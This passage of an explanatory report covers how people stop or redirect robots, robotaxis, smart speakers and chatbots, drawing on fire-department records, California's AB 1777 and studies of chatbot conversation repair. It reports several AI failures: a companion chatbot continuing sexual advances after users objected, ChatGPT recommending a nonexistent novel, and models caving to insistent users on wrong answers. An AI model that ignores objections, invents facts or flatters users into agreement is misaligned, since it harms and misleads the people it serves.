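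The worst injuries in these reports came from robots performing too close to people. A robot dancing in a shopping mall in Shaanxi, China, hit a child in the face and kept dancing (OECD, *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi*, 2026). At a science museum in Xiangyang, a robot demonstrating martial arts kicked a five-year-old girl in the face, and she lost four teeth (OECD, *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China*, 2026). After another robot kicked a child in the stomach, engineers said it had been working "as intended" (Prada, *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, 2026).

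That defence may be accurate, but it is not reassuring, because a robot playing back a kick will kick whatever is there unless something makes it check first. No bystander could have reacted in time to stop these kicks, just as Crane could not have stopped the nine-second deletion of his company's database. A barrier around the performance would have protected people far better than a stop button.

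Sometimes it is impossible to tell which of these happened. In late August 2026, a customer at an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia, offered a humanoid robot his hand, got no response and gave it a playful push. A few seconds later, the robot started punching and kicking. Monitor's *Robot v ruski trgovini napadel stranko* (2026) reports that two employees barely managed to stop it. Novinky's *Zákazník v ruském obchodě strčil do humanoida, ten zaútočil* (2026) reports that staff switched it off fairly quickly. Someone may have been operating it remotely.

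The scene may also have been a stunt. The shop published the video itself, and Jin (2026), in *Робот устроил драку с людьми в российском магазине*, points out that a woman behind the counter hardly reacted. The video is therefore weak evidence about robots, or about how well two people can restrain one.

### Smart speakers and cameras at home

Household devices are mostly easier to stop because there is no risk of them falling on someone. In November 2017, neighbours in Pinneberg, near Hamburg, called the police about loud music from a flat at around 2 a.m. Nobody answered the door, so the police had a locksmith open it. They found an Amazon Echo, a speaker that runs the voice assistant Alexa, playing music in the empty flat, and they unplugged it. The tenant came home to find that the lock had been changed, and received a bill for the locksmith.

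He said that the speaker had started by itself. Amazon later said that someone had started the music remotely through a streaming app on the customer's phone, which would make this another case of a device following a command. The police had no way of knowing that, and they had no account or app, but they could still stop the music by unplugging the speaker.

Unplugging doesn't stop a device with a battery, and it turns off all of a device's functions, including the ones people want. Some people therefore cover the camera or microphone instead. Opaque tape over a lens blocks the picture completely, and anyone in the room can see the tape, but tape over a microphone only muffles the sound. The Echo has a built-in mute button that, according to Amazon, cuts power to the microphones.

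*Alexa, Are You Listening?* (Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub, 2018) found that smart speaker owners rarely used privacy controls such as the mute button. It drew on a diary study and interviews with 17 owners, and on interviews with 17 people who did not own a smart speaker. The researchers thought the controls were a poor match for the owners' needs. A muted speaker can't respond to its wake word, so muting it removes the main reason for having it. The sample of owners is too small to show how common it is to cover or unplug a speaker instead.

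A more recent case shows why people may want a control that doesn't depend on software. In 2024, Australia's ABC News reported that hackers had taken over Ecovacs robot vacuums in several American cities. One owner in Minnesota changed his password and restarted the vacuum, but it began moving again almost immediately, and a voice shouted racist abuse through its speaker. He switched it off and put it in the garage.

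### Barriers for robot vacuums

Most trouble with robot vacuums is mundane, and owners usually deal with it by changing the room. Forlizzi and DiSalvo (2006), in *Service Robots in the Domestic Environment*, studied how households used the Roomba, an early robot vacuum, and concluded that homes and robots should ideally adapt to each other. In practice, households did much of the adapting. Sung and colleagues (2007), in *My Roomba is Rambo*, interviewed 30 owners and found that they put effort into fitting the vacuum into their homes, and some rearranged their furniture.

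Many of these owners liked their vacuums, and they were not always fixing a fault when they did extra work for them. Sung and colleagues connect that work with affection for the machine, so moving a chair for a Roomba is closer to Dix's idea of appropriation than to an emergency measure. Both studies describe vacuums that had no map of the house. Many current models build one, and their owners can mark forbidden areas on it in an app. A box in a doorway still has the advantage that a guest can use it without the app.

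Picking up a Roomba is also a safe way to stop it, because its motors stop when sensors detect that the wheels have dropped away from the body. But lifting an X2 by mistake could injure someone.

A barrier works only if the vacuum can detect it. An early Roomba turned away from a box because the box pressed against its bumper. A phone charger's cable was too low to press the bumper, so owners had to pick it up off the floor to keep it out of the brushes.

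## How do outsiders and passengers control driverless cars?

People outside a driverless car usually stop it by standing in front of it or putting something in its way. Making it move again is much harder and generally takes someone at the company that runs it. Passengers have more controls, including a button that makes the car pull over, but this doesn't help if the car has already stopped in a bad place.

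A robotaxi, or self-driving taxi, has no driver whom people can wave at, shout at or reason with, and only the passenger has the app. Bystanders therefore stand in its path, signal by hand, put an object on or in front of it, or phone the company.

People often try several techniques at once. In February 2023, a Waymo robotaxi crept towards a hose that San Francisco firefighters were using. A police officer shouted "No! You stay!" at it, according to Mission Local (2023). In body-camera footage, apparently of the same incident, an officer says he will light a flare to keep the car off the hose. Kerr (2023) reports that the police got the car into park and waited for Waymo to collect it.

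### The coning protests of 2023

Coning means putting a traffic cone on the bonnet of a driverless car so that it stops and stays where it is. Safe Street Rebel, an anonymous San Francisco group that campaigns against cars and for public transport, made the technique famous with a "Week of Cone" in July 2023. State regulators were then about to vote on whether Waymo and Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, could carry paying passengers throughout the city at all hours.

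*Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) describes a video in which the group told people to find a cone, make sure the car was empty and gently place the cone on its bonnet. The group said in the video that the cars blocked buses and emergency vehicles, added to traffic and were "a surveillance nightmare". Kerr went out with some members for *Anonymous protesters immobilize driverless cars using traffic cones*, and they also objected to being "unwilling beta testers". One organiser said they had liked the image of a common traffic cone disabling a car that had cost billions of dollars to develop.

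The group's rules were not to cone cars on bus routes or cars with passengers, but members considered any other busy street acceptable. Kerr watched them run up to one car, find people inside and wish them a good night. By August, the group had coned cars dozens of times, according to KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*.

Cruise replied that obstructing its cars disrupted free rides for late-night workers and food deliveries to people in need, and could cause congestion. Waymo called the protest vandalism and unsafe, according to The Premier Daily. Cruise had a point about congestion, because a coned car blocks its lane until someone removes the cone, and blocked streets were one of the group's own complaints. The protest drew a lot of attention but did not stop the expansion, which regulators approved three to one in August.

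### Why a cone stops the car

Neither company would tell reporters why a cone disables its cars, but the general reason is fairly clear. A driverless car's software uses sensors to work out what is around the car, then plans a path. If it can't confirm that the path is clear, it stops the car, because stopping is usually less dangerous than driving into something.

Ziwen Wan, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, told KQED that developers make the software as conservative as possible because a safety violation would be so serious. As a result, a car may brake sharply or stop in the road when it could safely have continued. Wan studied open-source data, not Waymo's or Cruise's own software, so his explanation is about driverless cars in general.

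The cone's position probably matters too. A car can steer around a cone on the road, but not one on its bonnet, because that cone moves with it. Mission Local instead attributes the effect to the cars treating cones as signs of an emergency. That may be part of the reason, but cones on the road didn't always work. At a fire department drill in April 2023, a Cruise car stopped at the firefighters' cones, then drove into the work area and through the jet from a hose.

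The public therefore gained an unplanned way to stop the cars. It requires no account or training, and it works equally well for someone who wants to harass a passenger.

Protesters put cones on cars whether or not anything was wrong with them, so most of their cones were not folk control in the sense of regaining control of a misbehaving system. Firefighters at San Francisco's Station 5 did use a cone to control a misbehaving car on 28 July 2023. A Cruise car had driven up to a parked fire truck during the crew's morning checks, and it did not move when one of them approached. They put a cone on its bonnet and phoned the company. Cruise's representative asked them to remove it so that someone could move the car remotely, but the officer left it there until an employee arrived. The cone gave the crew some protection against the car being moved by remote staff as well as by its own software.

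### How fire and police crews coped

The Station 5 report is one of many. According to Mission Local, the fire department had written 55 reports of driverless cars interfering with its work by 8 August 2023, most of them since May. In late June, SFist (2023) put the year's total at 39. The fire chief gave a total of 66 in July, counting from May 2022.

The true number of incidents was probably higher. The City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), slides from a meeting with the companies' regulators, lists almost 600 reported incidents of all kinds since driverless service began and calls this "likely a fraction" of the total. It adds that Waymo and Cruise did not disclose how often their cars had impeded emergency crews.

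The San Francisco Fire Department's *Unusual Occurrence* reports describe what crews tried, often with times. They give only the department's side, and crews had more reason to write up a failure than a quick success. But the reports show that most techniques worked only some of the time.

| What crews did | When it worked | When it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Stood in front of the car | 26 April: a Cruise car froze, though it then blocked the only open lane | 28 June: a Waymo car stopped, then crept forward |
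| Put a chock (a wedge) against a wheel | 20 April: it held a Cruise car at a fire | 28 June: the same Waymo car drove over the chock and left |
| Spoke to the company over the car's intercom | 26 April: remote staff guided the frozen Cruise car past the fire engines | 25 April: a Waymo employee said he understood, but the car did not move |
| Turned off their emergency lights | 6 August: a Cruise car could reset and turn away from a crash scene | 11 August: a Cruise car stayed where it was |
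| Drove the car themselves | 5 August: a crew switched a Waymo car to manual mode and moved it | 29 April: Waymo refused permission to a firefighter already in the driver's seat |

Many of these crews wanted the car to leave, and standing in front of it does not achieve that. In another incident on 26 April, an officer waved his arms and walked towards a Cruise car to direct it around a fire engine. The car moved closer to the engine instead, which the officer wrote "made things worse" because it nearly trapped a hose. The crew then prodded the car and pounded on its windows until one rolled down and they could talk to someone.

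Turning off the warning lights makes sense when the car has stopped because of them, but the lights also protect people working in the road. While firefighters were treating an injured police officer at the crash on 6 August, another officer turned off the warning lights and moved the patrol car that was shielding the firefighters and their patient so that the Cruise car could get out. The crew described this as unsafe in their report.

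Reaching the company often took minutes, and the person who answered could not always move the car. On 9 May, a Waymo attendant told a firefighter that neither of them could move a car that was blocking a truck from its station. The window started to close while the firefighter was still leaning through it. On 7 June, a Waymo car kept a fire engine from leaving for a medical call, and getting the car into manual mode took more than eight minutes. A Waymo car had already blocked the same station once that week.

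Firefighters have stopped a driverless car by force at least once. On 22 January, a Cruise car kept driving towards firefighters and their hoses at a fire on Hayes Street. One firefighter shouted at it twice and banged on the bonnet, then smashed a window, and the car stopped.

The most serious report is about a pedestrian hit by a vehicle on 14 August. Paramedics wrote that two stopped Cruise cars blocked the way out, that police tried and failed to take manual control of them, and that someone had to move a police car so the ambulance could leave. The patient died 20 to 30 minutes after reaching hospital. The crew believed the delay contributed to the death, but their reports do not say how long it lasted, and a senior officer later asked for that information. Because the patient's injuries were so severe, the report is weak evidence that leaving sooner would have saved the patient.

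### What changed in training and vehicle design

Crews were already learning techniques for dealing with the cars in 2023. On 31 May, a Cruise car was creeping towards firefighters about to put away their equipment. One of them moved the unit mounted where a wing mirror would normally be, "as we have been instructed". The car stopped briefly, and its screens showed that it had reported a collision. It then crept to within 18 inches of the fire engine and parked beside it. Nobody from Cruise spoke over the speaker, and a few minutes later the car cleared the message and drove off. It is not clear who had taught the crew to do this. The technique is hard to recommend because it made the car report a collision that had not happened.

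Senior officers did not want crews to do the companies' work. One wrote that drivers could not be expected to put out cones or flares at every fire to educate the cars. Officials told Mission Local that the companies' representatives had made every effort to be good partners, "but they do not have a good product".

The number of incidents had fallen by early 2024. The Verge Today's *Driverless car chaos in SF is on the decline* attributes most of the fall to Cruise taking its cars off the road after one dragged a pedestrian. The fall is therefore poor evidence that training or better software had solved the problem.

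Waymo promised more changes after a power cut in December 2025: a software update for all its cars, better emergency procedures and updated training for emergency crews. By then California had passed a law requiring driverless car companies to train police and firefighters, though that requirement had not yet taken effect.

### The passenger in the circling Waymo

Passengers can speak to the company and end a ride early, but they may not know how. On 9 December 2024, a Waymo taking Mike Johns, a technology entrepreneur, to the airport in Phoenix, Arizona, began circling a car park. His video of the ride spread in January 2025. The car circled eight times, according to WTAM's *Passenger Got Trapped In Driverless Cab As It Endlessly Drove In Circles* (2025). Waymo put the delay at five minutes, and Johns caught his flight.

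A support agent spoke to Johns over the car's speakers after Waymo received an alert. Fortune's *A Waymo passenger filmed his self-driving cab losing control* (2025) reports that the agent said there might be a "routing issue" but could do little to stop the car from circling. She could not control the car directly, so she told Johns to use his app.

Waymo provides a control for ending a ride early. Its support site tells passengers to tap "Pull over" in the app or on the screen in the car. According to Kowatek's *I'm getting dizzy*, Johns's spokesperson said Johns was "not immediately aware" of the button and did not have a chance to use it before he spoke to the agent.

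The button might not have worked. It tells the car to find a safe place to stop, rather than cutting the power or applying the brakes directly, so it relies on the car's software, which was already failing to get the car out of a car park. In that respect, pressing it is more like typing "stop" to a software agent than pressing an emergency stop. But a fault in following a route need not affect a car's ability to pull over, so the button was still the obvious thing to try first.

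The Autopian doubted that Johns was ever really trapped, and called much of the reporting hyperbolic. But passengers can't use a control they don't know about, and the agent could have told Johns which button to press.

Passengers in the fire department's reports often dealt with a stopped car by getting out and walking away, which left it in other people's way. On 5 June 2023, a passenger left a Waymo car in front of a fire station whose crew needed to reach someone who was short of breath. A firefighter got into the car and spoke to a Waymo employee, who took more than two minutes to move it. On 24 June, passengers stayed in their car and pressed its help button, but Waymo's support team could not reverse the car remotely.

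### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing. Mijares Torres (2025) reports in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* that some stopped mid-ride.

Waymo designed the cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully that day, according to a Waymo statement that Stanford CIS quotes. But the cars occasionally sent Waymo's staff requests to confirm that it was safe to continue. The power cut caused a spike in these requests, and the backlog delayed some replies.

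A backlog like this builds up whenever requests arrive faster than people can answer them:

backlog = (requests per minute − answers per minute) × minutes

Suppose cars send 30 requests a minute and the staff can answer 20. After ten minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and a car that joins the queue then will wait five minutes. The same staff could easily keep up on a normal day, with ten requests a minute. Each car stops safely when it needs help, but hundreds of cars stopped at once can block a whole district.

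Stanford CIS points out that some of the robotaxis were also blocking one another, which made recovery harder because staff might have had to free particular cars first. The power cut added to the difficulty by disrupting mobile networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of cars could freeze in an earthquake, flood or fire if they lost contact with remote staff.

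The pull-over button is little help to a passenger once the car has stopped at a junction, and a cone is even less help to the people stuck behind the car. They need a way to move it to the side of the road, which only Waymo's staff or someone with access to the manual controls could do.

Smart Cities Dive reports that during the power cut, Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park so that it could bring the cars back to its depots in waves. The company said its software update would let the cars cross dark junctions "more decisively". By removing some confirmation requests, the update should shorten the queue, but it also means that staff check fewer of the cars' decisions. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often staff would have disagreed with the software.

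Smaller incidents like this had happened in San Francisco before. In August 2023, nearly a dozen driverless cars stopped after a concert and blocked the surrounding streets, according to Kerr.

### California's rules for emergency crews

California's main response to the problems of 2023 was a bill called AB 1777. It became law on 27 September 2024, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*, but its section on emergency crews took effect only on 1 July 2026. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted detailed regulations on 28 April 2026, and their matching requirements for robotaxis also took effect on 1 July.

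The text of the law, in AGORA's *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024), requires companies to do several things that the crews of 2023 had needed:

- Run a dedicated phone line for emergency officials whenever their cars are on public roads, and answer within 30 seconds.
- Fit each car with a two-way voice device through which officials nearby can reach a remote operator within 30 seconds.
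- Give police and firefighters access to any system in the car that lets a person on the spot move it, and train them to use it.
- Order their cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an emergency official's request.

The request to clear an area is called an emergency geofencing message. An official can identify the area by a street address, a junction or map coordinates, and must state how long the restriction will initially last.

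Under the regulations, in California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company has two minutes to issue the order to its fleet. The department's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), says that any car already inside the zone must exit, but the regulations set no time by which the area must be empty. During the drafting, commenters objected that the proposed rules went beyond the law, and the DMV revised its definition of an avoidance area to follow the law's wording.

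The 30-second limits would have helped the crews who knocked on windows for minutes without reaching anyone. They would have done less for the crew on 25 April 2023, who reached someone at Waymo and still had to take another street. The important requirement in such cases is that remote staff be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it "or" make it move as an official directs. Read literally, the "or" might let a company comply with staff who can only immobilise a car, which would not have helped a crew stuck in its station. The regulations use the same wording.

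The manual override rule also has a gap, because it applies only to cars that have such a system, and a car built without a steering wheel or pedals might not. The regulations require companies to monitor their cars over a backup communications network and to describe what happens if the connection fails. This addresses part of what went wrong in the power cut, but the deadline for answering emergency crews does not shorten the queue of ordinary cars waiting for confirmation.

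Federal law may also limit the state's rules. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, notes that requirements such as the voice device may encroach on the federal road safety regulator's authority. Under AB 1777, the regulator's rules take precedence where they conflict with the state's.

Only emergency officials, including police officers, firefighters and dispatchers, have the new powers. Someone who finds a robotaxi blocking their driveway has no right to an answer within 30 seconds and no access to the manual controls. In an emergency, they can call 911 and ask the dispatcher to contact the company or have the area cleared. Otherwise, they still have to phone the company as an ordinary caller or try to get the car to respond.

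## How do people get a chatbot or voice assistant back on track?

People usually correct the mistake, supply missing information or reword the request. In the largest study of such attempts, specific corrections tended to work better than rewording. When a chatbot has built on an early misunderstanding, the evidence favors opening a new chat and putting every requirement in the first message.

### The usual moves

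People used most of these techniques before today's chatbots existed. Myers, Furqan and colleagues (2018), in *Patterns for How Users Overcome Obstacles in Voice User Interfaces*, watched 12 people use a voice-controlled calendar. When it misheard them, they often spoke more slowly or distinctly, and they tended to guess at what might work rather than use the on-screen help. Beneteau, Richards and colleagues (2019), in *Communication Breakdowns Between Families and Alexa*, put an Amazon Echo Dot in ten homes for four weeks and analyzed 59 breakdowns. Family members coached one another on what to say, and the researchers concluded that the families did most of the repair work.

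| Move | Example | Fault it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating | Saying "set a timer for ten minutes" again | Background noise, or an unlucky answer |
| Speaking more clearly | Stressing "ten" | A misheard word |
| Rephrasing | Asking for a "countdown" instead of a "timer" | Wording the system does not handle |
| Correcting | "You left out the density" | One mistake that the user can identify |
| Asking for less | Requesting a paragraph instead of a report | A task that is too big or an answer that is too complicated |
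| Starting again | Opening a new chat | Earlier messages that mislead the model |
| Giving up | Looking the answer up elsewhere | A task the system cannot do |

Users often can't tell which fault they are facing. If a chatbot can't open a link, for example, rewording the request won't help, but pasting in the text of the page will.

### What happened in 249,834 Claude conversations

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied a random sample of conversations from 25 April to 9 May 2026 on Claude.ai, the website for Anthropic's chatbot. The sample includes free and paying users but leaves out Anthropic's agents, such as Claude Code. The Stanford University researchers wrote the questions but never saw the conversations. Anthropic ran the questions through Clio, a tool that uses a language model to label each conversation, group similar ones and report the totals.

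The first question was whether a conversation contained "a moment of friction, breakdown, difficulty, or misalignment". This broad definition covers wrong answers and failed attempts, but also rounds of clarification that many users would consider normal. If the conversation did contain such a moment, the model described what caused the friction and how the user responded. It then labeled the friction "productive" if it led to clarification, better understanding or better output, "unproductive" if it led to confusion, delay or failure, and "mixed" if it did some of each.

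Friction appeared in 49.7 percent of conversations. In 42.0 percent of those, the user and the model both contributed, typically because the user left something out and the model guessed wrong. The model alone caused the friction in 38.6 percent, mostly because of limits on what it could do, and the user alone caused it in 19.4 percent.

Users actively tried to recover in 78.7 percent of the conversations with friction. They made a direct repair, such as giving a correction or missing information, in about half of the conversations with friction, and reworded or repeated their request in 22.3 percent. "Active" only means that the user took the initiative, so it includes people who used urgency or claims of authority to push past a refusal. Passive users told the model to fix the problem without saying how, or changed the subject.

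Some responses went better than others:

| What the user did | Share with a productive outcome |
|---|---|
| Challenged the model's reasoning | 81.5% |
| Asked for simpler output | 80.3% |
| Corrected a factual error | 76.8% |
| Checked for a misunderstanding, for example with a clarifying question (all types) | 67.1% |
| Made a direct repair (all types) | 61.8% |

Shao and colleagues report that rewording led to unproductive outcomes more often than the other types of response. The outcome was unproductive in 19.8 percent of cases when users changed only the language of a request, and in 40.4 percent when they reworded a request after removing an image. These are failure rates, while the table gives success rates. Because some outcomes were labeled "mixed", subtracting one rate from 100 doesn't give the other.

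These are correlations, so a user who switches from rewording to challenging won't necessarily raise their chances to 81.5 percent. People choose their response to fit the problem. Someone who can challenge a step in the model's reasoning already understands the subject and has found a specific fault, which the model can probably fix. Someone who rewords a request may be doing so because the model can't do the task at all, in which case any other response would have failed too.

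The outcome labels may also overstate how well challenges work. If a user objects and the assistant agrees and changes its answer, the transcript looks like progress, even if the user was wrong. The researchers checked the labels only lightly. They compared the model's labels with their own on ten conversations per question, taken from a public collection, and found 56 percent agreement. They then revised the questions until agreement on those same conversations reached 100 percent, which is weaker evidence than a good score on new conversations. Privacy rules also kept them from checking any labels against the Claude conversations.

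The study provides very little evidence about starting again, so judging that technique requires experiments. The study found restarts in only 0.8 percent of conversations with friction, but it counted a restart only if it happened within the same chat. If a user gave up and opened a new chat, the data would show one conversation that ended badly and perhaps another, unlinked, that went smoothly. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the figure could be too low. The true figure could be many times higher, and some users who seemed to abandon a task may have finished it in another chat.

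### How an early wrong guess stays in the chat

Each time a user sends a message, the software normally gives the model the conversation so far, including the model's own replies. A wrong guess in one of those replies becomes part of the input for the next one, and it stays there even after the user corrects it.

An arithmetic problem from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* illustrates this. Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. Eight melt each hour, so his pile grows by 12 an hour and he needs 60 ÷ 12 = 5 hours.

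Now suppose that the user mentions the melting last. By then the chatbot may have answered "three hours", which is 60 ÷ 20. When it learns about the melting, it might keep that answer and patch it. In three hours, 24 snowballs melt, and replacing them takes another 1.2 hours, so the new answer is 4.2 hours. This is still wrong, because snowballs also melt during the extra 1.2 hours. If the user objects and the chatbot patches again, it adds 0.48 hours:

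3 + 1.2 + 0.48 + 0.192 + … = 5

Each objection brings the answer closer to five hours, but no number of objections gets it there. If the user instead gives all the facts at once in a new chat, the chatbot has no three-hour answer to revise. Real errors rarely follow such a regular pattern, but the example shows how a user can make accurate corrections, see some improvement each time, and still be better off starting again.

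*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) calls this problem context pollution and describes it as a difference between two probabilities:

P(correct | user's messages and model's replies) < P(correct | user's messages alone)

This holds only on average, and only if the user's messages contain everything the task needs. For example, a chatbot can't shorten the second paragraph of a draft it wrote without access to that draft.

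### Does opening a new chat help?

The main evidence is a set of simulations in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. The researchers split 600 complete instructions for tasks such as programming, arithmetic and summarizing into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one at a time. Performance fell even in two-message conversations. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, it was on average 39 percent lower than when the model received the whole instruction at once.

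For two of the models, the researchers also tested restating everything in the same chat, which makes it possible to compare that with a fresh start. The scores are averages over four types of task:

| How the model received the information | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction, all at once | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All the pieces in one message, in a new chat | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece at a time | 59.1 | 50.4 |
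| One piece at a time, then everything restated at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| One piece at a time, with all earlier pieces repeated in each message | 65.3 | 61.8 |

Restating everything in the old chat recovered about half of the loss, while giving the same information in a new chat recovered more than 90 percent. This is good evidence for the advice to start again, as long as the user includes all the requirements in the new chat.

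Luck also affects whether a new chat helps. When the researchers ran the same piece-by-piece task repeatedly, a model's good and bad runs differed by about 50 points on average. Someone who opens a new chat after a bad run will therefore often do better just by getting an average run.

However, the simulated users only added information. Unlike real users, they didn't object when the chatbot made a wrong assumption. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) criticize the test for this in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* and argue that the underlying problem is unclear requests rather than weak models. The experiments are therefore better evidence about requirements scattered over several messages than about corrections that fail.

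Newer models still have the problem. Liu and colleagues repeated the test on four of the tasks and revealed the pieces in a logical order, which should have made it easier. GPT-5.2 still fell from above 90 percent to 48.5 percent. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran the test on all six tasks with five models, including the later GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. The loss varied by task and model, and the models that did best with complete instructions did not necessarily hold up best over several messages.

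The loss also occurs in voice conversations. *SCB* (2026) found that four commercial voice systems scored between 5 and 25 points lower when details arrived over several turns than when they arrived together. These systems were fairly old, from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 families. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a similar loss in question answering, and letting the model look up documents did not remove it.

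#### Old replies or scattered requirements?

Starting a new chat removes the model's old replies and prompts the user to put all the requirements in one message. Li and colleagues tested the first effect separately. They took finished conversations, replaced every earlier reply from the model with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last answer again. Across 2,973 conversations, scores rose by an average of 2.7 points. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had lost more than 30 points in the original simulations, so the old replies seem to account for a fairly small part of the loss on average. Gathering the requirements into one message probably matters more.

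Some effects were much larger than the average. Li and colleagues also took 237 conversations that had gone badly and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7 percent of them, there was at least one reply whose removal improved the result, although most replies made no difference. Some of these improvements may be luck, since each conversation had several chances to improve, but in a comparison using one of the models, removing replies helped more than rerunning the conversation.

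*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* also focused on hard cases. Its method has a second model describe the task using only the user's messages, then replaces the conversation with that description and any earlier work it judged correct. On hard programming tasks, this raised GPT-5-mini's success rate from 15.8 to 64.4 percent. With three other models, a version of the method beat the full conversation in 33 of 36 comparisons. These hard cases may be a better guide to its value than the 2.7-point average, since people usually start a new chat because something has gone wrong.

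#### What to carry into the new chat

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* suggests asking the confused chatbot to consolidate everything the user has said, then pasting the result into a new chat. This saves typing, but it may carry the confusion over. In *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations*, when a second model could see the chatbot's replies while working out the task, results on two of three tasks were worse than with no intervention. Telling it to use only what the user had said did not solve the problem. A chatbot summarizing its own failed conversation may similarly include its misreading in the summary. It is safer for users to copy their own messages, or at least to check the summary for anything they never said.

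The students who told ChatGPT that it "forgot" something had a different explanation for the problem. Liu and colleagues tested a similar idea by adding a memory system that retrieves facts from earlier in the conversation, but this raised GPT-4o mini's score only from 53.6 to 56.5 percent. Having a second model rewrite the whole conversation as one clear request raised it to 73.9 percent. So the model usually had the facts available but had trouble putting them together.

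#### When starting again makes things worse

Starting a new chat is a poor choice if the work depends on what the chatbot has already done. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* includes customer-service tasks in which the model uses software tools and the results appear only in its own messages. Deleting those messages reduced every model's success rate to zero, and keeping the whole conversation worked best.

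As a compromise, users can go back to the last point where the conversation was on track and continue from there. *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025) tested a tool for this in 30 scenarios. The tool cut the text in the context by 58.1 percent but improved the quality of the answers by only 2.5 percent overall. Some chatbots let users do something similar by editing an earlier message, which usually replaces everything after it.

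Developers may eventually make much of this advice unnecessary. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to answer as well when a request is spread over several messages as when it comes in one. The models reached 92 to 100 percent of their single-message performance.

### Telling the chatbot to reset

Some people type "reset" or "ignore what I said earlier" instead of opening a new chat, but this leaves the old messages in the context window.

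In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) compared the two approaches using multiple-choice questions. A simulated user insisted on a wrong answer over several messages, then tried to undo the effect. The experiment tested seven models on two sets of questions, making 14 combinations. A combination counted as recovered only if the model's answers returned almost exactly to what they had been without the pressure.

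| Attempt to recover | Combinations that recovered |
|---|---|
| Asking the model to reset | 2 of 14 |
| Admitting that the earlier claim was wrong | 2 of 14 |
| Asking the model to check its answer | 3 of 14 |
| Replacing the conversation with a neutral summary | 11 of 14 |
| Deleting the conversation | 14 of 14 |

Deleting the most insistent message helped somewhat, but in the worst-affected combinations the models still favored the wrong answer, and the effect disappeared only when Shnaidman removed all of the pressure. Adding reliable information about the question raised accuracy from 36.8 to 92.9 percent, even with the old messages in place. However, he took that information from the test's own answers, which a real user wouldn't have.

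These results probably understate how well typed resets work. The standard for recovery was strict, and a reset often reduced the effect of the pressure without eliminating it. The models were also small and dated, and some of the larger ones recovered almost completely on one set of questions. But deleting the conversation worked every time, and it takes no more effort than typing "reset".

### Speaking as if the model were holding out

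Users who don't start again sometimes become more forceful, as when one student told ChatGPT "i said its A, so say that". Ammari and colleagues call this prompt escalation.

An experiment on pressure suggests why this is risky. In four of the models Shnaidman tested, the average probability of choosing a particular wrong answer rose from between 8 and 17 percent to between 83 and 97 percent after the simulated user insisted on it. A student who demands "A" may therefore get it whether or not it is right, so the model's agreement is almost no evidence that the answer is correct. Experiments on threats, payment and politeness are different because they change how a request sounds without supplying an answer.

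Other students gave the model specific corrections. One who was deriving equations for a chemical engineering problem noticed that ChatGPT had left out the density and supplied the corrected equation. Another told it never to use a certain programming function. These corrections identify what is wrong, so they resemble the responses that went well in the Claude conversations.

Some users responded to errors forcefully, but Ammari and colleagues found that students often became more polite. When ChatGPT kept giving wrong answers to a logic quiz and apologizing, one student patiently asked the question again and reassured it: "there is no issue tho".

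Many students ended the conversation without objecting. One was looking for recent young-adult fiction, and ChatGPT recommended a novel that did not exist, giving a plot summary and a publication date. When the student asked where to find it, ChatGPT suggested bookshops and libraries. The student then asked one unrelated question and stopped. Someone counting objections would miss this case, although the error is among the more serious in the study.

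The students' logs come from older versions of ChatGPT, some with a stated knowledge cutoff of September 2021. The logs are useful for seeing what people try, but they are a poor guide to how current models respond.

### Companion chatbots that ignore objections

Users of companion chatbots, which act as a friend or romantic partner, have more reason to try persuasion before starting again. Starting again may erase shared history or a personality that they have spent months shaping.

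*User-Driven Value Alignment* (Fan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) examined how people respond when an AI companion makes discriminatory remarks. The study analyzed 77 social media posts and interviews with 20 experienced users, and identified seven strategies, including gentle persuasion and expressing anger. It describes what users do and why they think it works, but did not test whether the companions' behavior improved. People who had given up on their companions would also have been less likely to take part.

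Persuasion sometimes fails. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, searched 35,105 negative reviews of Replika, a popular companion app, and found 800 that described unwanted sexual behavior. Some reviewers reported that the chatbot continued its advances after they had told it to stop. Negative reviews can't show how common this is among all users, but they show that users can't rely on a plain objection to stop it. Part of the reason may be that, as with other chatbots, the earlier advances are still in the conversation when the user objects, and the model may continue in the same style.

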